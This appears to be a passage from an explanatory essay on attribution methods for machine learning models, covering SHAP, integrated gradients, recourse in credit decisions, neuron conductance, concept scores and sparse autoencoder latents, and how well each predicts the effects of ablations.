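In SHAP's defense, the bound describes the worst case over a rich class of models, and we can learn more from the scores if we know that the model can't change direction sharply. For one feature, suppose the slope never changes by more than c when x changes by one unit, and the input is a distance D from the baseline. Then the slope at the input can differ from the score per unit of change by at most cD/2. For 4x − x², c is 2 and D is 3, so the gap can be at most 3. It is exactly 3 here, because the score per unit is 1 and the slope is −2. A score per unit above 3 would have guaranteed a positive slope at the input.

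Günther and colleagues reach a similar but more general conclusion. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down the possible models, meaning that the models that fit both the prediction and the explanation form a less complex set than the models that fit the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its members can fit random labels, known as Rademacher complexity. SHAP scores are informative about decision trees of small depth, but not about decision trees in general. Plain gradients give the exact slopes at the input, but they are not informative about differentiable functions in general, because a function may behave differently just beyond that point. They become informative when the functions have limited slopes and curvature.

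The worst-case defence therefore works when someone can show that the model is simple or changes slowly. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose these properties, or show that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input. Many of the models that people most want explained have no such guarantee, so the defence doesn't cover them.

Another reply is that the scores are correct as comparisons with the baseline. For 4x − x², a score of +3 at x = 3 means that the output is 3 higher than at the baseline of x = 0, so moving x back to 0 would lower the output by 3. On this view, the user is mistaken to treat a comparison over the whole distance as a forecast for a small step, because the axioms don't guarantee such a forecast.

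This seems right for a single feature, but less so for several. If the loan applicant's income fell from 60 to the baseline's 40 and nothing else changed, her output would fall by 20 points, from 75 to 55. Her income score is 17, because SHAP and integrated gradients give half of the interaction to years. So even changing a feature all the way back to its baseline doesn't always change the output by exactly the feature's score.

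Moving the baseline closer to the input would help with small steps. For 4x − x² at x = 3, a baseline of 2.9 gives a score of −0.19, or −1.9 per unit, which is close to the slope of −2. The theorem no longer applies because the baseline is now inside the neighbourhood the user cares about. But with one feature, the score is just the difference between the model's outputs at two nearby points.

### Querying the model directly

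Bilodeau and colleagues argue that understanding a model is not a well-defined aim until someone names a concrete task, such as finding out how income affects the predicted probability of default. They essentially recommend that the user then run the model on many inputs near the one in question and see how the output changes. For 4x − x², one extra run at x = 3.1 gives 2.79, which is less than the 3 at x = 3.

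Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 model evaluations are enough for ten features considered jointly, and they give estimates for other numbers of features. Exact SHAP scores can require about as many evaluations. Computing them for ten features by the marginal rule, with 20 reference inputs, takes 1,024 × 20 = 20,480. The user must be able to run the model, though, and must decide how far each feature may move.

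Cheon and colleagues developed a practical way to use direct querying in lending. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Cheon and colleagues say companies typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. They propose listing features by responsiveness instead, the share of possible changes to one feature that would get the person approved.

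In one small example, a model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve her with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always get her approved, so that feature has a responsiveness of 1. Age has a responsiveness of 0 because she can't change it. To compute these scores, someone first writes down the limits on each feature, for example that age can't change and that a count of late payments must be a whole number. The method then runs the model on each input that the person could reach within those limits.

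Cheon and colleagues also use SHAP to explain a refusal by a model built from many decision trees and trained on a public credit data set. None of the four features with the highest SHAP scores offers a way to get the loan. They include the person's age, which nobody can alter, and credit utilisation, where no possible change would lead to approval. Only two features do offer a way, monthly income and one that records multiple credit lines, and neither is among the four. Cheon and colleagues call such high-scoring features "reasons without recourse".

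Age may still be a reason for the refusal, and a person who suspects discrimination would want to see it. Cheon and colleagues acknowledge that the law has several purposes and that their method serves only one of them. The method also changes only one feature at a time. If every feature has a responsiveness of zero, either nothing the person does will help or she has to change two or more features together. The method also doesn't show how large a change she needs.

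### Why good advice has to jump

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) show in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that even advice from direct queries has a limitation. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a person can reach her goal by moving her features no further than some fixed distance, moving them in the direction of the scores leads to a point that reaches it. If she can't, the scores can be anything. They call a method robust if its scores change continuously with the features, so that two nearly identical people get nearly identical scores.

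"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" proves that for almost any goal that depends only on the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method is both recourse sensitive (its scores point in a direction that reaches the goal whenever one exists) and robust (its scores change continuously with the input). For example, suppose f(x) = x², and someone wants to raise the output by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2. If x is above 0.75, only moving right works, so the score must be positive, and if x is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the score must be negative. A continuous score must therefore be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though moving either way would reach the goal.

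In Fokkema and colleagues' one-feature examples, the scores from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad always change continuously, so both methods must fail at recourse for some models. For x², SmoothGrad's score is 2x, which is zero at x = 0, so it gives no direction there. For integrated gradients, the example is a bell-shaped curve, e^(−x²), that peaks at the baseline of 0. Someone who wants to lower the output should move away from the peak, which means right from x = 3 and left from x = −3. But the output is the same at both points, so completeness gives them the same negative score, which can't indicate opposite directions.

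Similar failures occurred with a model that checks profile pictures. It accepts a picture if the average brightness of the person differs enough from that of the background. For one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of zero, SHAP gave every pixel a tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave every pixel a large positive score. Changing all the pixels equally doesn't change the contrast, so none of these scores showed how to make the picture acceptable. Darkening the background would have done so.

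Unlike the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, this one doesn't require completeness or linearity, and it is a conflict between two desirable properties. It also applies to methods that look for the smallest change that achieves the goal. For example, if someone near the centre of a circle wants the shortest way out, a small step across the centre reverses the direction they should take.

For recourse, Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first. That seems sensible, since two similar people can get opposite advice that works for both. The conflict also disappears for some simple models. If the inputs with an acceptable outcome form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest acceptable point is always unique and changes continuously with the input. A linear model with a pass mark has a convex region of this kind.

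For other models, they suggest reporting every direction that works instead of a single list of scores. They also suggest describing the input by more abstract features that make the model linear. For x², the new feature would be the square. The advice would then always be to raise it, but someone at x = 0 would still have to choose between moving left and right.

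## Do attributions over learned features explain more?

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by first learning features inside the network and then scoring them. Whether these scores explain more than scores for the original inputs depends partly on which axioms they still satisfy and partly on how well they predict how the network behaves when someone changes it.

### Integrated gradients through a neuron

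The simplest units to score are the network's own neurons, since training has already defined them. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extended integrated gradients to neurons with a score called **conductance**. By the chain rule, the slope of the output with respect to an input is a sum with one term for each neuron in a layer, and conductance keeps these terms separate. For a neuron y,

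conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂xᵢ dα

with the slopes taken along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x.

Take the two earlier networks that both compute (x₁ − x₂)², A through a neuron for the difference and B as x₁² − 2x₁x₂ + x₂². For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the conductances are:

| Neuron | Through x₁ | Through x₂ | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
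| A: x₁ − x₂ | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| B: x₁² | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B: x₁x₂ | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| B: x₂² | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In each network, the contributions through x₁ add up to 6 and those through x₂ add up to −2, which are the inputs' ordinary integrated gradients scores. But the scores in the last column differ between the networks, so conductance, unlike integrated gradients, does not satisfy implementation invariance.

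Most of the other axioms carry over. The conductances in any one layer add up to the change in output, so completeness holds for each layer. If the output is a weighted sum of neurons, each neuron gets its weight times the change in its activation, as in network B. A neuron gets zero if the output doesn't depend on it or if it doesn't respond to the inputs.

Symmetry can fail, however. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) shows that total conductance is equivalent to the path version of integrated gradients. As the input moves along a straight line, the neurons in a layer follow their own path, which is usually curved. Suppose one neuron computes x, another computes x², and the output is their product. As x goes from 0 to 1, both neurons also go from 0 to 1, and they play the same part in the output. But because their path is curved, the first gets 1/3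 of the credit and the second gets 2/3. Dhamdhere and colleagues defend conductance as a mathematically natural way to split integrated gradients, not as the only acceptable method.

They also tested conductance by **ablation**, which means switching off part of a network and measuring how the output changes. They switched off filters in an image network, which are groups of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image. For each of 100 images, they switched off the ten filters with the highest conductance, one at a time. The correlation between conductance and the drop in output was 0.79. When they repeated this with a simpler score, the neuron's activation times its slope, the correlation was 0.92. They discount that result because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a slope. But the simpler score is still the better choice for predicting the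 effect of a single ablation.

Conductance did better than the simpler score at finding filters that characterise a whole class of images. A classifier that used only five filters reached 69% accuracy when conductance selected them and 57% when the simpler score did. With 20 filters, the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 88% and 84%.

### Concepts that recover the predictions

*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) learns new units and then scores them with the Shapley formula. These units, called concepts, are directions in one layer's activation space. For each part of an input, such as a patch of an image or ten consecutive words, the method measures how far the activation points in each concept's direction and sets small values to zero. A small extra network then rebuilds the layer's activations from these values alone,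 and the rest of the original network predicts from the rebuilt activations. Training adjusts the concepts and the extra network to maximize the probability of the correct labels. It also rewards concepts that lie close to parts of the training inputs and differ from one another.

The value function for a set S of concepts is the share of the network's accuracy that S recovers:

η(S) = (accuracy from S − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the original network − chance accuracy)

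ConceptSHAP scores each concept by its Shapley value for η. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the dummy axiom and additivity with respect to accuracy, so the scores add up to the share of accuracy recovered over a data set, not to the output for one input. A concept that changes the predicted probabilities but never the top label would count as a dummy.

Yeh and colleagues applied the method to a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Four concepts had a completeness score η of 0.97. If the network's own accuracy is 90% and chance is 50%, this score means an accuracy of about 89%. To check the concepts, they added phrases typical of each one to the end of every test review. Before this, the network's average output was 0.516, where higher means more positive.

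| Concept | Some frequent words | ConceptSHAP | Output with phrases added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
| 2 | not, too, even | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| 3 | love, character, life | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| 4 | excellent, wonderful, perfect | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The output moved in the direction that the words suggest, which is good evidence that the network uses something like these concepts. But the second concept has the highest score, while the first moves the output far more. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second helps with mildly negative reviews, which the first misses. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show which concepts lower the output. (The published scores add up to 0.901, although efficiency requires 0.97, so they can't all be exact.)

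They also tested whether the method finds the right concepts, using artificial images with up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the image patches closest to each learned concept and named the shape they shared. On average, participants identified all five relevant shapes with this method, 3.9 with principal component analysis (a standard way to find directions in data) and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method for finding concepts. There is no list of correct concepts for a real network, so this kind of test is only possible on artificial data.

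### Latents and the leftover

Sparse autoencoders supply longer lists of units, with thousands of latents for a single layer. To score them with integrated gradients, we can write the layer's activation a as the sum of its latents zⱼ times their directions dⱼ, plus a leftover r that the autoencoder fails to rebuild. The change from a baseline activation a′ is then

a − a′ = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z′ⱼ) dⱼ + (r − r′)

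Multiplying each term by the average gradient of the output along the line from a′ to a gives one score per latent and one for the leftover. The scores add up to the change in output.

The leftover can matter much more than its size suggests. In the earlier example, a single latent rebuilt the activation (3, 3.5) as (2.7, 3.6), leaving (0.3, −0.1). Suppose the rest of the network computes 4a₁ − 3a₂ and the baseline is zero. The output is 12 − 10.5 = 1.5, but the rebuilt activation gives 10.8 − 10.8 = 0. The latent therefore scores 0 and the leftover scores 1.5, although the leftover has less than 1% of the activation's squared length. Without the leftover, every score would be zero and the list would explain none of the output.

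*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula in which only one unit changes at a time, while the others take the values that follow from the actual input. The integral then equals the effect of switching that unit from its baseline value to its actual value. Someone planning an ablation wants to know this effect, but the scores no longer have to add up to the total change in the output. For the loan applicant, they would again come to six points too many. So even with learned units, we have to choose between scores that fully divide up the output and scores that exactly predict the effect of switching each unit.

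The three methods keep these axioms:

| Axiom | Conductance | ConceptSHAP | Integrated gradients over latents, moved together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | within each layer | for recovered accuracy | if the leftover gets a score |
| Dummy | yes | for recovered accuracy | yes |
| Symmetry | can fail | for recovered accuracy | yes |
| Implementation invariance | no | no | no |

Scores for latents violate implementation invariance more than scores for neurons do, because they depend on the autoencoder as well as on the network. Two people who train autoencoders on the same layer can therefore get different scores for the same prediction.

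### Predicting an ablation

A developer who finds a latent for some unwanted behaviour will probably want to switch it off. Researchers often look for such latents by correlation, choosing those most active when the behaviour occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, tested whether this correlation predicts the effect of intervening on a latent. They used four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an autoencoder at one layer, and eleven tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They selected latents using 7,063 prompts and measured the effects of interventions using another 1,755.

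In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent ranked first by an observational measure hardly changed this probability, but switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

A latent can predict the output without affecting it, so correlation can mislead here for the same reason that the conditional value function can credit a column the model doesn't use. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that observations on natural prompts can't determine the effect of changing the activations in a direction in which they never vary. The gradient can determine that effect, at least for small changes, because it is computed from the network itself.

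They compared two predictions for each ablation. One came from the gradient, and the other from a linear probe, a straight-line fit of the output to the activation in the latent's direction at the last position in the prompt. These are the shares of ablations for which each prediction had the right sign, among those that changed the output at all:

| Model | Gradient | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
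| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe appears to do worse than chance partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the last position, so it predicts no effect for a latent that is active only earlier in the prompt. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents selected for a task had a clear gradient score but a probe prediction near zero. The gradient's accuracy is still impressive, because switching a latent off completely is not always the kind of small change that a gradient approximates well.

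Gradients also helped to choose latents. The latent with the highest gradient score had the largest measured effect in 16 of 28 comparisons, compared with three for the observational measure's top latent and one for the probe's. These tests added a latent's direction to the activations, scaled to the latent's highest observed activity. At five times that amount, most gradient predictions were off by more than half of the actual effect.

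This is the best evidence so far that scores over latents can predict interventions. However, the scores were plain gradients, not integrated gradients, so the results don't show that completeness helps. The study shows that gradients are better than correlations for scoring latents, but it didn't compare latents with neurons or input words.

### Are ordinary neurons enough?

Arora and colleagues question that decision. They looked for circuits, small sets of units responsible for a behaviour, in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour was subject–verb agreement, such as preferring "are" to "is" after "The parents". They scored every unit, kept those with the highest scores and replaced the activations of the others with their averages. A good circuit preserves the model's preference for the correct verb with few units. They trained on 300 pairs of sentences per task and tested on 40 more.

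Earlier comparisons had favoured latents over neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons wrongly used the outputs of the model's feed-forward blocks as neurons, instead of the activations inside the blocks. Using the inner activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than latent circuits with integrated gradients, but RelP, which treats each non-linear step as a fixed multiplier, closed that gap. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly.

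So the result depends on replacing integrated gradients with RelP. Arora and colleagues describe integrated gradients as noisy in deep models and needing a lot of computation to be accurate. Their version of it needed ten gradient computations per score, while RelP needed one. RelP's scores keep the same total from layer to layer, which is a form of completeness, so the result is not a reason to give up that axiom.

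A second test asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high scores for this question and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. Suppressing the ones associated with Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron was enough in most cases to make the model answer with the state instead of its capital. The interventions are convincing, but the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and acknowledge that the full circuits are still too large for a person to interpret easily.

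Neurons are themselves learned features, because training determined what they compute. The study therefore casts doubt on the need to learn a second set of features on top of them, but it doesn't favour pixels or words over learned features. Arora and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, one by Kantamneni and colleagues and one by Wu and colleagues, as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse autoencoders on practical tasks, which raises the same doubt.

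Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, asked two further questions about circuits. Do the same units recur across examples of one task, and does removing a task's circuit harm that task more than others? They studied six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For each example, they took the 10% of units with the highest scores, and a task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. The scores came from a method based on integrated gradients:

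| | Whole components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of an example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from removing the task's own circuit | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

A component here is an attention head or a feed-forward block. Components recur from one example to the next, but removing one task's components harms the other tasks about as much as it harms that task. Neurons are specific to a task but rarely recur across its examples, so a list of neurons for one example doesn't describe the task. This isn't necessarily a fault, since adding 2 and 3 may well require different neurons from adding 47 and 38.

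Li and Subramani tested whether latents combine both advantages in Gemma-2-2B. Latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons. The two were about equally specific, with an extra loss of 28.3% of the original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Li and Subramani call this result preliminary, and it covers only one model.

The choice of scoring method also had a large effect. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either. For whole components, the circuits that integrated gradients and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Learning better units wouldn't remove the disagreement between the methods, because both scored the same units.

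### Latents near the cutoff

Researchers also score the connections between latents in one layer and latents in a later one, which produces an attribution graph. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon et al., 2025) used integrated gradients to rank these connections in a tiny language model and in GPT-2 Small, then cut the weakest and measured how far the model's output probabilities shifted. Autoencoders that shared features between layers did better on this test, relative to the number of possible connections, than autoencoders trained separately. So some of the complexity in such a graph comes from the autoencoders rather than the model.

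Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found a further problem in autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of latents. The study's main autoencoders, for the model Pythia-70M, keep the 16 highest-scoring latents out of 32,768. An attribution graph uses slopes to predict how switching off one latent changes the latents in the next layer, and it assumes that the same 16 stay active there. In five pairs of public autoencoders, switching off one latent changed which latents were active in the next layer in 74 to 89% of cases.

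A small autoencoder shows what happens. It has two latents, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and keeps only the one that matches the activation better:

| Activation | Latent kept | Rebuilt activation | Leftover |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.9) | first | (2, 0) | (0, 0.9) |
| (2, 1.1) | second | (1.25, 1.66) | (0.75, −0.56) |

The activation moves by only 0.2, but the rebuilt activation moves by about 1.8, and the leftover moves almost as far in the opposite direction.

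Li corrected the graph by predicting every latent's score and then selecting the top 16 again. On an error scale where predicting no change scores 1, this reduced the typical error in the predicted latents from 0.739 to 0.121. Li then put the predicted latents back into the model and checked how well they predicted its preference for the correct verb form:

| Prediction | Average error in the model's output |
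|---|---|
| original graph | 0.146 |
| corrected graph | 0.285 |
| no change at all | 0.237 |

The better prediction of the latents gave a worse prediction of the output because Li's test kept the leftover at its old value. When latents enter and leave the selection, the rebuilt activation changes more than the real activation does. In the model, a change in the leftover cancels this excess, which couldn't happen in the test. This was one task on one small model, but it suggests that the leftover is not harmless noise.

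Integrated gradients also did well in another of Li's comparisons, on autoencoders that Li trained. Averaging the slopes along the whole intervention and then selecting again brought the error in the predicted latents below 0.00001, compared with 0.017 for the corrected graph. This follows from completeness, because the path runs from the actual state to the state after the intervention. But the method takes several gradient computations for each intervention, and rerunning the model gives the same answer. Even for all 48 interventions at one position, rerunning the relevant part of the model took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for building the corrected graph.

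### Other seeds, other features

Li also trained autoencoders on the same layers from six random starting points. Only 20% of the directions in one run had a single counterpart in another. Matching latents one to one recovered 22% of an attribution graph, while matching each latent to a combination of latents recovered 57%. So the autoencoders captured much of the same information but divided it differently among their latents.

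The selection rule added to the disagreement. For the latents active in one run, combinations of latents from another run recovered 85% of the graph, but this fell to 47% when the combinations were limited to latents active in the second run. Most of the drop came from latents just below the cutoff. The drop was similar for two runs that started from the same point but were trained on the data in a different order, so fixing the random seed would not be enough to prevent it.

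This weakens any claim that a particular latent is the network's own unit. If the latent for some concept in one run is a mixture of three latents in another, its score will be spread over those three, and the axioms give no reason to prefer either set of latents. The same problem arises when choosing whether to describe an input by x₁ and x₂ or by their sum and difference.

Scores over latents aren't automatically more stable within one autoencoder either. Mamalakis and colleagues measured how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, for a model that separates people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls. With a simple gradient method, this measure was about 5.6 for both raw activations and latents. Using a second network trained partly to produce stable scores lowered it to about 5.1 without the latents and to between 1.0 and 1.6 with them. The latents therefore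 helped in combination with that network, but scores trained to be stable aren't necessarily more accurate.

### A common test

Each of these studies compares only some of the options. Guo and colleagues compare gradients with correlations for latents, and Arora and colleagues compare neurons with latents. To find out whether learned features explain more, researchers would need to score input words, neurons and latents in the same model, then test how well each set of scores predicts the effects of the same interventions.

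The choice of interventions matters because each method has an advantage on its own units. Latent scores are well suited to predicting what happens when someone switches off a latent, while word scores can't be applied to that question without an extra rule. It would be fairer to change the text, for example by replacing "parents" with "parent" in a sentence that tests grammatical agreement. Word scores predict the effect directly, while neuron and latent scores predict it from the change in each unit's activation. The researchers could then add interventions inside the model to see what neuron and latent scores offer that word scores can't.

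Researchers should choose the interventions before computing any scores, then compare the sign and size of the predicted effects with the measured ones. They should include the plain gradient and a prediction of no change as baselines, since both did better than more elaborate methods in some of the experiments above. They should also repeat the latent scores with several autoencoders and account for the part of the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

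If latents predicted the effects better than the same number of neurons, that would justify training autoencoders. If neurons did as well, the features the network learned in its own training would be enough. If word scores matched both, looking inside the network would not have helped with this task. The test would still be weak evidence of human understanding, because a program can use 200 scores that no person could follow. To test understanding, the researchers would have to show people the scores and ask them to make the same predictions.
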